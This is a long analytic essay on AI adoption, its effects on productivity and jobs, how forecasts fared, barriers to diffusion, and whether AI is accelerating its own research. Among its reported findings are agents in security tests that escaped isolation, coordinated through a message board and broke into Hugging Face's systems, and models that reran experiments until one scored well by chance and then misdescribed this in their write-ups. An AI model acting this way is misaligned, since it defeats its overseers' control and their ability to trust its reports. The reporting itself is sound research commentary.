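Large firms are the most likely to use AI. In Willison's analysis of the six Census surveys up to early October 2026, an average of 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used it, compared with 21.1% of those with five to nine. But firms with one to four employees were more likely to use AI, at 23.3%, than those with five to nineteen. Yotzov and colleagues found higher use at younger and more productive firms, and lower use at firms with older directors. So AI is spreading through both large incumbents and very small businesses, some of them new.

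AI adoption varies as much by industry as by firm size. In early May 2026, 39.7% of firms in the information sector, 33.9% in finance and insurance, and about 14% in retail used AI, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Bonney and colleagues found rates of 50 to 60% among very large firms in information, finance and professional services. In Lazer and colleagues' survey, AI saved at least an hour a week for 74% of workers in information and technology and 20% of those in hospitality and service jobs. It saved that much time for 59% of workers with a graduate degree and 20% of those who had finished only high school.

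Differences between occupations explain only part of this. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, used four waves of the Real-Time Population Survey between August 2025 and May 2026. They showed workers the ten most important tasks in their occupation, then asked which ones they regularly did and which of those involved generative AI. They call adoption "widespread but shallow" because people use AI across many occupations and tasks, but in most of them fewer than half of workers do. Since non-users do nearly the same work as users, use could grow a great deal without any improvement in the models.

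Bick and colleagues also tested the "exposure scores" that economists use to predict where AI will be used. The scores accounted for 5% to 53% of the variation in adoption across occupations, depending on the score. Clerical workers used AI less than predicted, perhaps because of privacy and compliance rules, and people with a lot of autonomy used it more. AI companies' chat records can't easily replace surveys, because the software that sorts chats by task usually has no record of the user's occupation and so files too many chats under generic headings. More than 15% of OpenAI's chats were classified as editing written material, a task that belongs to the occupations of only 2.4% of workers.

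The ranking of countries depends on whether one counts people or firms. The AI Index reproduces Microsoft estimates that rank the United States 24th in the second half of 2025, with 28.3% of people using AI, behind Singapore at 61% and the United Arab Emirates at 54%. The same report also cites a different source, which puts use among working-age Americans at 53%. In the executives' survey, the United States has the highest adoption by firms of the seven countries. World Bank figures cited by Orrell show that 42.7% of formal American firms use AI, compared with 23.4% of formal Indian firms, and the gap is wider for advanced applications. Comin and Mestieri found a similar pattern in earlier technologies.

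### Effects on productivity and jobs

Trials and workplace studies have found large productivity gains on particular tasks. The AI Index cites studies in which AI raised marketing output by half, software developers' productivity by 26% and customer-support staff's by about 15%. Economy-wide gains are much smaller. In the revised survey, executives estimated that AI had added 0.2 percentage points a year to productivity growth over three years.

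The two findings are compatible. If AI assists with 5.7% of tasks and makes workers about 20% more productive at them, it raises overall productivity by roughly 1%, or about 0.3 percentage points a year over three years. Shallow use should therefore have produced only small effects so far, and those effects are weak evidence about what deeper use would do.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve Board staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) also judge AI's effect on total productivity to be small. They think the recent rise in American productivity growth began before generative AI spread. They find clearer signs of AI in investment and prices, and conclude that data-centre construction has raised the prices of memory chips and other components enough to increase headline inflation. Financial results also suggest that AI has had little effect on total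 productivity. An analysis by the investment firm Apollo, summarised by Orrell, found that revenue per worker had risen at the seven largest technology companies but stayed flat at the other 493 firms in the S&P 500 share index.

Effects on total employment are hard to find. The Census Bureau has asked firms how AI changed their number of employees in the past six months. Tabarrok reports that in the winter of 2023–24, 2.8% of firms reported an increase and 2.6% a decrease. In the winter of 2025–26, when far more firms were using AI, the figures were 2.3% and 2.0%. These figures don't show how many jobs were gained or lost, and they exclude businesses that closed because of AI. Bonney and colleagues found that firms that had built AI into more of their functions and invested more in it were more likely to report cutting jobs. After accounting for those factors, they found no such link for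 use by individual workers.

Young workers in occupations exposed to AI are the main exception. The AI Index reports that employment of American software developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen nearly 20% since 2024, though a fall in one occupation could have other causes, such as earlier overhiring. Yotzov and colleagues cite stronger evidence from Brynjolfsson and co-authors, who used payroll records to compare workers while allowing for shocks to their employers. That study estimated a 16% relative decline in employment for the same age group in the most exposed occupations. Yotzov and colleagues also cite a Danish study that found almost no effect on earnings or employment up to 2024. Carollo and colleagues think AI is affecting people early in their careers and a few narrow occupations, and that most of the transition is still to come. They did most of their analysis in June 2026, so it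 can't reflect the models released that autumn.

### Revenue as a second measure

AI companies' revenue provides a measure of use that doesn't depend on people's memory or the wording of a survey question. In early 2026 OpenAI had annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) of about $25 billion and Anthropic about $19 billion, according to the AI Index. By July their combined total had reached $100 billion, by Todd's count. Their revenue more than doubled in about half a year, while the share of American firms using AI was on course to take 21 months to double. Most of the revenue growth must have come from heavier spending per customer, from customers abroad or from individuals, because too few American firms were buying AI for the first time to account for it.

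Revenue is also an imperfect measure of adoption. The figures come from company statements and press reports, and accounting practices differ, so the AI Index treats them as evidence of a trend rather than as precise amounts. When prices fall, use can grow much faster than sales. Revenue leaves out almost all free use. A study in the AI Index asked Americans how much they would have to be paid to give up generative AI for a month, and estimated its value to them at $172 billion a year, far more than the companies earned from American customers. Revenue can also overstate AI's effect on firms, because it counts spending on failed experiments the same way as spending on tools that replace a department. The total is still small compared with the economy, since $100 billion is about a third of 1% of annual US output.

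### How the forecasts fared

In October 2026, Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI predictions from himself, AI experts, the public and superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting world events). Todd, who had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility, concluded that almost everyone had expected too little. The errors differed considerably by subject.

| Subject | Forecast | Outcome |
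|---|---|---|
| Capability: score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Capability: score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Capability: length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
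| Use: share of work tasks that AI assists with | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Use: combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Effects: GDP and employment | No large effect by now (most forecasters) | No large effect |

Forecasters were most wrong about AI's capabilities. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, expected FrontierMath scores to reach 97% in 2030, but models reached that score more than three years earlier. In December 2024, the median forecast among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve a famous open mathematics problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. AI appears to have solved one, the Navier–Stokes problem about the flow of fluids, in September 2026. By contrast, revenue reached the forecast level only about five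 months early, and the forecasts of economic effects were right.

Todd chose which predictions to score, and they are not independent tests, because a single acceleration in model development could have caused progress to exceed all the capability forecasts at once. He also lists predictions that were too high, and now thinks his own median forecast of $225 billion in AI revenue at the end of 2026 may prove too optimistic. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 in which AI surpasses people within a few years, also predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, estimated that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the pace it described, and they later raised this to about 75%. But the scenario's revenue forecast was too low. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September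 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

Firms have predicted their own adoption fairly well over short periods. In the winter of 2025–26, their answers to the Census Bureau implied that 22% would be using AI within six months. The actual share was 19.8% in early May and 24.6% by October. Executives did worse over a longer period. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, 75% expected their firms to use AI at some point in the next three years, but 78% were already using it in the next wave, within months. Executives in that wave again expect little change, with a net 4% of firms moving from no AI to some over three years.

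## Do the barriers that slowed earlier technologies apply to AI?

American factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors, mainly because owners had to rebuild the factories around them. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to face similar delays. Their critics reply that an AI able to do a person's whole job could join a workplace much as a new employee does, so firms would have little to rebuild.

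### The case for slow diffusion

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will take decades to transform the economy. They argue that methods, products, early adoption and later adaptation each have their own speed limit, and that fast progress at one stage does not raise the limit at the next. Narayanan's slides illustrate the stages with large language models (methods), code editors that use them (products), individuals who make simple apps for themselves (early adoption) and "extreme personalization" (adaptation). Adaptation requires organisations and laws to change, as well as individual habits.

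Two of their examples are disputed, notably in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario. The first is the self-driving car, which illustrates the limit on products. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned to beat any human at chess by playing itself for a few hours, and its lost games harmed nobody. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software let the cars drive in harder conditions and so collect better data. That loop took more than two decades because the risk to people kept developers from making each round much larger than the one before.

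The second example, hospital software, shows the limit on adoption. Epic, which supplies medical records systems, sold a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier listed about 50 kinds of software that predict people's behavior to help officials or companies make decisions about them, in areas such as criminal justice and child protection. Most still used simple, decades-old statistical formulas. Regulators reinforce this caution through rules such as those for medical devices in the United States and the European Union's AI Act.

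They add that some knowledge comes only from experiments on people or organisations, such as drug trials or changes in economic policy. Societies probably won't let AI developers expand such experiments quickly, and in their view shouldn't.

All these limits lie outside the AI system, so Narayanan and Kapoor think their argument would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast. They apply the same argument to recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates the research that produces better AI. In a passage reproduced in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, they write that better technical design can't overcome the external bottlenecks to building and deploying powerful systems. They concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if recursive self-improvement happens.

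### The case for rapid diffusion

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, compares the spread of AGI to the arrival of skilled labourers rather than to the spread of cars or trains. Cars needed roads, filling stations and mechanics before they were much use. A new skilled worker needs some instructions and access to the firm's files, and the firm already has managers, job descriptions and procedures for taking on staff. AGI in Binder's sense would fit into the same system, because a manager could give it a task as she would a competent contractor.

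In some ways, advanced AI would be easier for companies to absorb than new employees. A company with one good AI engineer can run a thousand copies for the price of the computing power, instead of finding, hiring and training a thousand people. The AI could also do much of its own installation, such as connecting old databases and rewriting procedures. Where an established firm was too resistant to change, founders could staff a new one with AI from the first day and avoid having to reorganise.

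The AI Futures Project argues that some AI use already avoids the barriers that slowed earlier technologies. A hospital that buys a sepsis tool has to hold meetings, pay the supplier, hire specialists to install it and train its doctors, but a doctor who wants a second opinion from a chatbot can just type in the treatment plan. The group cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. It argues that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious institutions, and that the boldest users determine how fast AI spreads.

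These figures count people who use AI at all. They include a doctor who checks a plan with a chatbot, even though the doctor still makes the decision and no one has lost a job to the software. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly note that 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, but it assisted with at most 3.5% of working hours. The AI Futures Project answers that time is a poor measure of importance, since people spend only a few minutes a week on Amazon. That is fair, but a tool can be important without eliminating its users' occupations.

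Binder accepts that diffusion takes time, but he calls a few years of it a rounding error because nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. That is reasonable for predicting when an automated economy will appear, but those few years determine how long existing firms and workers will have once AGI exists.

Binder's comparison also assumes an AI that does not yet exist. He wrote in August 2026 that current systems were not close to AGI and that he had failed to automate his own job. Until an AI can learn a role, detect its own mistakes and work for months without supervision, employers have to build products and procedures around what it cannot do, much as Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

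### What greater capability does to each barrier

Reliability improves with capability, but proving it takes longer. A hospital that can tolerate one serious error in 10,000 cases needs about 30,000 consecutive cases without one to be 95% confident that the true rate is that low. A single hospital with 30 cases a month would need 83 years to reach that number, while a thousand such hospitals pooling their results would need a month. Wide use therefore shortens the wait, but someone has to allow it before that evidence exists. The count also restarts whenever the developer replaces the model, so very fast progress could mean that cautious buyers never have enough evidence about the current version.

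The AI Futures Project attributes the long development of self-driving cars to inefficient learning. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and some are passable after ten or twenty hours, so developing a self-driving car need not take two decades. But a teenager already has about sixteen years of experience of how objects and people move. A bad teenage driver also endangers only the people near one car, while a flaw in a driving program affects every car that runs it. More efficient learning would shorten the time needed to build a good driving program more than it would shorten the time needed to show that a million copies are safe.

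Tacit knowledge is skill that people have but can't fully explain, such as a carpenter's feel for the grain of wood. Autor's lecture slides, *LAIbor Economics* (2026), use it to explain how AI differs from traditional computing. A conventional program needs written rules, so work that people learn through practice was hard to computerise. AI that learns from examples doesn't need those rules, and as it becomes more capable, much of this barrier disappears for skills with many recorded examples, such as translation.

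Greater capability helps less where little is written down. Training data rarely includes why one customer gets 60 days to pay, or which manager must hear of a problem before the meeting. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. In their own test, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that frontier agents wrote. Still, an AI that could learn on the job would pick up a firm's habits as a recruit does, and its copies could share what it learned. Greater capability would probably shorten the delay to the time one good apprenticeship takes.

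How much a firm must reorganise depends on how much of the possible gain it wants. It can give AI the tasks of an existing job almost at once, but this limits the gain, as it did for the factory owner who replaced his steam engine with one large motor and kept the old shafts and belts. If AI drafts a contract in a minute and the contract then waits nine days for three people to approve it, the client hardly notices the time saved. Larger gains require a firm to change who decides what. *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital* (Farach, 2026) cites emerging evidence that firms are already flattening their hierarchies as they adopt AI, and models AI as capital that lets each manager supervise more people.

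More capable AI shortens the technical part of reorganizing a firm, such as designing the new structure and moving the data. It does little to overcome resistance from, for example, a department head who would lose her department. New firms avoid this internal resistance, but they still have to find customers, raise money and obtain permits, so their advantage is smaller in industries where those requirements matter more.

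Liability could slow the adoption of AI because someone has to pay when something goes wrong. Lawyers who cited court cases invented by AI have had to answer for it. A more capable system makes fewer mistakes and should therefore be cheaper to insure, but it still cannot pay damages or lose a licence. If an AI company agreed to cover its systems' mistakes, as an employer covers its employees', this barrier could fall as soon as the contract was signed. If the company declined, customers would keep a person in charge of each serious decision, however good the system became.

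Licensing rules restrict who may do a job, and they stay in force until someone changes them, however capable AI becomes. A ban on AI legal advice, which Kapoor and colleagues mention as an example of resistance to useful technology, would apply even to a program that outperformed every lawyer. Binder expects such rules to slow AI but not stop it, since investors could build automated factories in whichever state or country allowed them. He also argues that the fastest growth would come from construction, machining and assembly, so AI's ability to replace doctors or lawyers would matter little. His argument is strongest for goods, which can cross borders. Hospital patients need treatment where they are, under local law, so humans could keep providing licensed local services long after manufacturing had changed.

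The AI Futures Project suggests that superintelligent AI could get around even legal barriers by persuading officials to cut red tape. That is possible in principle, but it assumes officials would follow the advice of the systems they regulate.

People's trust in a technology depends only loosely on how capable it is. Kapoor and colleagues note that self-driving cars meet resistance although they are safer than human drivers. The AI Futures Project gives an opposite example. After an untested update, the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours. Its owner briefly withdrew it, but when it returned, people went back to asking it factual questions. People seem to forgive a cheap tool they chose themselves much more readily than a machine that could kill them or that someone else chose for them. Greater capability may therefore speed up private use of AI without making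 people equally willing to let it run hospitals and courts.

### Competence and coordination

*Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), a new paper from Google DeepMind, offers a different explanation for why capable AI has so far changed the economy little. Its model separates competence, or skill at particular tasks, from coordination, or the ability to work well with others. AI becomes "supercompetent" once it beats every human at every task, and "supercooperative" once it coordinates so well that an all-AI firm's output per worker keeps rising as the firm grows.

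Their worked example has six coders, six writers and two coordinators. A coder scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and a writer the reverse. A firm needs both skills, so its competence is the harmonic mean of its workers' average coding and writing scores, which penalises weakness in either. A coder or writer working alone has a competence of 1.8. A firm with equal numbers of each averages 5 at both skills, so its competence is 5. An AI that scored 3 at both would have a competence of 3, higher than a coder or writer working alone but lower than that firm.

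Coordination determines how large a firm should be. If c is the average coordination score of its workers and m is their number, the example sets:

output per worker = competence × e^(1.75m/(1 + m)) × (1 + m)^(c − 1)

The middle term is the gain from dividing up the work, which comes quickly and then levels off. The last term is the burden of coordination, which lowers output per worker as the firm grows if c is below 1. In that case, output per worker peaks at a firm size of 1.75/(1 − c) − 1. For human specialists, c is 0.75, so the peak is at six people. At 0.90 the peak is between 16 and 17 workers, and at 0.99 it is at 174. Above 1 there is no peak, because output per worker keeps rising with firm size.

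Greater competence raises output but doesn't change the best firm size. When Imas and colleagues add AI with roughly average human competence and coordination to their model, everyone keeps their job but pay falls, from 4.15 to 2.90 for specialists and from 2.41 to 1.30 for coordinators, where 1 is the cost of running one copy of the AI. If the AI then becomes superhuman at both tasks but coordinates no better, its firms still have about seven members. Coordinators now earn slightly more than specialists, because they make very productive copies work better together. If the AI's coordination level rises above 1 instead, a single giant AI firm takes over any large enough market, even if the AI's task skills are modest. Human firms survive in small markets, where no firm can sell enough to benefit from enormous scale.

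The speed of displacement depends on which AI ability improves. In one variation, people and AI work in the same firm, which gradually cuts all its specialists as the AI's task skills rise from 3 to about 3.3. In another, they work in separate firms, and the AI's task skills stay at 4 while its coordination improves. All twelve specialist jobs remain until coordination reaches about 0.85, then disappear at once. At that point an AI firm of about eleven copies makes 13.7 units per copy, and a human firm of six makes 13.8 per person. Since a person and a copy cost the same in this variation, a slight further improvement makes every human firm uncompetitive. So jobs can disappear suddenly even if AI doesn't pass the supercooperative threshold.

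Imas and colleagues support their account with evidence that AI agents still work together badly. In one set of tests, groups of language-model agents failed at 41 to 87% of tasks, though that study dates from 2025. Noam Brown of OpenAI said in September 2026 that less than a tenth of recent breakthroughs came from agents working together. They also cite security tests in July 2026 in which about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated set up a message board and exchanged 70,000 messages, and some 700 of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This example is harder to interpret, because it was a failure of control for the testers but also suggests that agents can already organise themselves in the hundreds.

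Imas and colleagues stress that their results are not forecasts. Their model compares where an economy would settle before and after AI improves, not how long the change would take. It assumes that firms form and dissolve freely and that nobody has to retrain or obtain a permit, so it describes what would happen without the barriers above. We can't use it to determine whether poor coordination or slow reorganisation explains AI's small effect so far, since both would leave firms looking much as they do today. Imas expects AI's impact to appear in wages before it appears in employment.

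### Where the two sides agree

In July 2025 several people from the *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* camps met at a workshop to look for strong disagreements about the next few years, and found none. The two camps published a joint statement in Asterisk that November. They agree that AI will spread gradually until "strong AGI" exists, which they define as systems that learn, adapt, work alone and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and do nearly everything people do faster and more cheaply. They also agree that if companies built and deployed such systems within a decade, the result would not be normal at all. The claim that AI is a normal technology is therefore partly a prediction about which systems will exist.

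Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with the *AI 2027* team about whether anyone can build strong AGI in a laboratory. According to *Lab vs. Life*, another response to the essay, researchers in *AI 2027* develop superintelligence in relative isolation, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor think progress comes from repeated contact between research and real use. If they are right, strong AGI can't arrive long before the economy has adapted to its predecessors, because developers would build it partly through that adaptation. If the *AI 2027* team is right, a fully developed AI worker could arrive in an economy that has barely begun to prepare.

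The *AI 2027* team, Narayanan and Kapoor all thought AI might soon match experts on most existing tests, yet still be unable in 2029 to book a flight to Paris reliably on an ordinary website. The *AI 2027* team thought developers would plausibly fix such failures within five years and probably within ten. Narayanan and Kapoor thought it would probably take much longer, and they expect people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least 50 years. Both groups also thought AI would probably not be able to discover new science independently by early 2029, but by the autumn of 2026 it had already solved long-standing open problems in mathematics. That weakens the case for slow improvement in capability more than the case for slow diffusion, because AI can prove a theorem without customers, permits or patients.

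Narayanan and Kapoor's newer work puts less weight on doubts about capability. In November 2026 they and Rishi Bommasani announced a research organisation, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and call it transformative, but think that human and organisational change will limit its effects more than capability will. Kapoor and colleagues place this view on a chart of how seriously people take AI's potential and how seriously they take the bottlenecks. Many AI executives are high on potential and low on bottlenecks, since they expect superintelligence to remove the bottlenecks. People who treat today's professions and institutions as fixed are the reverse. Kapoor and colleagues want more work from people who take both seriously.

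Kapoor and colleagues use the example of medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery but clinical trials would still take years. They think analysis should start from this delay and then turn to how testing could be made faster, for instance through computer simulation or different rules. Reform can't remove all of the delay, because a drug's effect on five-year survival takes five years to observe unless researchers can find an earlier measure that predicts it. But governments and hospitals could choose to shorten the time spent waiting for approvals or recruiting patients.

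## When does AI progress speed itself up, and how much growth would follow?

How soon strong AGI could arrive depends partly on how much AI can speed up the research that improves it. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine cleverer than any person could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) explains why it might not, even if AI did all the research. Each improvement may be harder to find than the last, or the research may run short of something AI can't supply, such as computing power.

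### How strong the feedback has to be

Their model tracks algorithmic efficiency. If efficiency triples, developers can train an equally capable AI model with a third of the computing power. The computing power needed to match GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, has since fallen by a factor of 700.

Two feedback loops affect how fast efficiency improves. In the direct loop, existing algorithms make new ones easier or harder to find. In the core loop, better algorithms produce more capable AI, which then helps to find better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues describe each link with an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1%. The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities along it. Progress shows self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that it keeps getting faster with no increase in human researchers or computing power, if:

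direct loop + core loop > 1

Suppose the direct loop has a strength of 0.4, 1% better algorithms make AI 1% more capable, and 1% more capable AI speeds up discovery by 0.5%. The core loop then has a strength of 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, and the total is 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9. Each time efficiency doubles, discovery speeds up by only 87%, so efficiency's percentage growth rate falls by 7%. If 1% better algorithms instead made AI 1.4% more capable, the core loop would be 0.7 and the total 1.1. The growth rate would then rise by 7% with each doubling.

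Crossing the threshold makes little difference at first. If the first doubling takes a year, ten doublings take about 14 years when the total is 0.9, 10 years when it is exactly 1, and 7.5 years when it is 1.1. Progress can also accelerate below the threshold if companies keep adding researchers or computing power fast enough.

In industries from farming to semiconductors, the direct loop alone has been well below one, so steady progress has required ever more research. Studies of software and AI algorithms find the same, so the case for self-sustaining acceleration depends on the core loop.

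The core loop can also weaken as it runs. Suppose training has two parts that each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cuts that part's use to zero, training still needs half as much computing power as before. Similarly, a program that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts, in which the total rises above one for a while and then drops back.

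### How strong it is now

To estimate the strength of the core loop, Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. One point is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, two of Anthropic's models. They rearrange the condition so that three quantities multiplied together must exceed one:

return to research × effect of capability on research × effect of algorithms on capability > 1

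They set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They estimate the effect of algorithms on capability at 6.5, which means a tenfold gain in efficiency adds about 15 points to the index. The effect of capability on research must then be more than 1 / 6.5, or about 0.15, so each additional point must make AI research at least 15% more productive.

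The actual figure seems to have been lower. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and in a 2026 survey Anthropic's staff said Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think staff overestimated the gain, and human work is only part of research, so the true figure was probably below 9%. But that figure is an average over more than a year, and Cunningham's team expects the gain per point to rise as AI improves.

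The 15% threshold is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list another estimate, by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year. That would lower the threshold to about 7%, below the 9% estimate. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months, so research inputs may now be growing much faster than before. If they grew fivefold a year while efficiency still tripled, the threshold would rise to about 23%. The calculation is more useful for showing what to measure than for deciding whether AI has passed the threshold.

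### Evidence from Anthropic

The most detailed evidence since then comes from the evaluation group METR, where Cunningham also works. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, reviewing internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

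METR based its public estimate on Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, but other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure was 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

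Outsiders can't check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redactions include the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement that nothing yet seen would prevent further acceleration. Mowshowitz also notes that scores for released models alone would fit a single jump in the spring of 2026. Including the unreleased models makes the case for a lasting change of pace much stronger.

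Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if overall progress doubled, AI would have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Capability depends on algorithms and training compute. If the two had contributed equally and compute kept growing at its old rate, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast to double the total. New algorithms require human work and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, tripling the rate of discovery takes about nine times as much work. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra's rough estimate for the present is tenfold. She adds that this is close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic staff informally report.

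Even if the twelvefold figure is right, public evidence doesn't settle whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold. Going from a fourfold gain to a twelvefold one would exceed 15% per point only if the newest internal models were less than about seven points above those behind the fourfold figure, or about three and a half points if human work is half of research. No public evidence makes that comparison, and staff may overestimate their own gains by different amounts at different times.

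A doubled pace also does not show that the acceleration sustains itself, because AI companies are rapidly buying more chips and giving more of their capacity to AI agents. One large increase in the number of agents could make progress faster without making it keep accelerating. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) nevertheless judged it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

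The volume of code is a less reliable indicator. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own view, calculates that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone must have made researchers more than twice as productive. Some of his colleagues disagree. A reader's comment on Kwa's note gives a reason for caution. The reader says AI lets their team test more product ideas, but the team finds good ones about as often as before.

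### A test of invention

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of whether AI can invent a training method without human help. Epoch AI chose a recent technique called Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. It then took two models that had not seen the technique, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and gave each 3,000 hours of computing on graphics chips to invent a new method that beat a strong existing one.

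Fable 5's method produced no improvement. Sol's achieved 35% of the human technique's gain on a generous reading, but only 15% after Epoch AI accounted for how much it slowed training. It also appeared to copy older methods. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until one scored better by chance, and neither described this fairly in its write-up. Researchers who used such agents would have to check every result, which would reduce the time saved.

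Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably seen the technique during training. Astra came closest, rebuilding part of it, while Fable 5.1 tried to implement it but stopped after several poor results. So the models had trouble both thinking of an idea and implementing it. The test covers only one invention, though, and Owen and Bye say the models did far better than those of a year earlier would have.

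METR's and Epoch AI's findings are compatible. METR estimated how much AI speeds up a company full of expert researchers, who can choose the problems and reject bad results. Epoch AI measured what AI achieves without such experts. AI can make experts much faster and still be a poor replacement for them. As long as it is a poor replacement, the supply of experts limits the core loop.

Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish between narrow capabilities, which help AI improve algorithms, and broad ones, which raise economic output. They think self-sustaining acceleration is more likely to come first in narrow capabilities. Progress might then be fast in software and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but stay slow in messier work. METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, so it is weaker evidence about AI that could run a warehouse or negotiate a merger. Narrow progress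 could still lead to broad progress, for example if it produced an AI that learned new jobs quickly.

### When some tasks still need people

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, gives the main reason even very capable AI might raise growth only modestly. When machines make one kind of work cheap, that work becomes a smaller part of the economy, and the tasks that are still hard to improve come to make up most of the costs. Later work calls these tasks "weak links". For example, if only people can lay foundations, a house can't go up faster than people can lay them, even if the plans, bricks and wiring are free.

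Suppose production involves 20 tasks, each with a twentieth of the workers, and AI does 19 of them at almost no cost. How much output can rise depends on whether the replaced workers can move into the remaining task, and on the elasticity of substitution, which describes how well more of one task can make up for less of another. The elasticity is zero if production needs every task in fixed proportions, like the steps in building a house.

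| Elasticity of substitution | Maximum output if replaced workers can't move | Maximum output if they all move |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No increase | 20 times |
| 0.5 | 20 times | 400 times |
| 1 | No limit | No limit |

Under fixed proportions, output does not grow if replaced workers can't move to the remaining task, but it rises twentyfold if they all do. That increase assumes that a former accountant, for example, does the remaining task as well as the people already doing it and has the tools for it. If only a fifth of the replaced workers could move, output would rise less than fivefold. Retraining also takes time, so moving workers might remove the limit over twenty years but not over two. Once everyone has moved, output can grow only as fast as people get better at the remaining task or machines take over part of it.

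The same reasoning applies inside an AI laboratory. If researchers spent half their time coding and needed code and other work in fixed proportions, eliminating coding time would at most double both their output and the amount of code they used. Eightfold growth in code therefore means that coding used to take up most of their time, that the proportions aren't fixed, or that much of the new code adds little. Computing power for experiments is harder to replace, because saving time on coding doesn't give researchers more chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an inconclusive attempt to measure how well labour can substitute for experiments in AI research.

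How long a bottleneck lasts also depends on how much computing power machines will eventually need to do the task. The economist Pascual Restrepo models an economy in which AGI can do every essential task, given enough computing power. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) changes that model so that physical work takes far more computing power than thought. This reflects Moravec's paradox, the observation that walking across a cluttered room is often harder for machines than doing algebra.

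In Bara's example, half of production is cognitive and half physical, and an hour of physical work needs ten million times as much computing power as an hour of cognitive work. Computing power grows 22% a year. AI can take over the cognitive half after 11.5 years but the physical half only after 92. In the meantime, the economy can grow about 10% a year because the example uses an elasticity of one.

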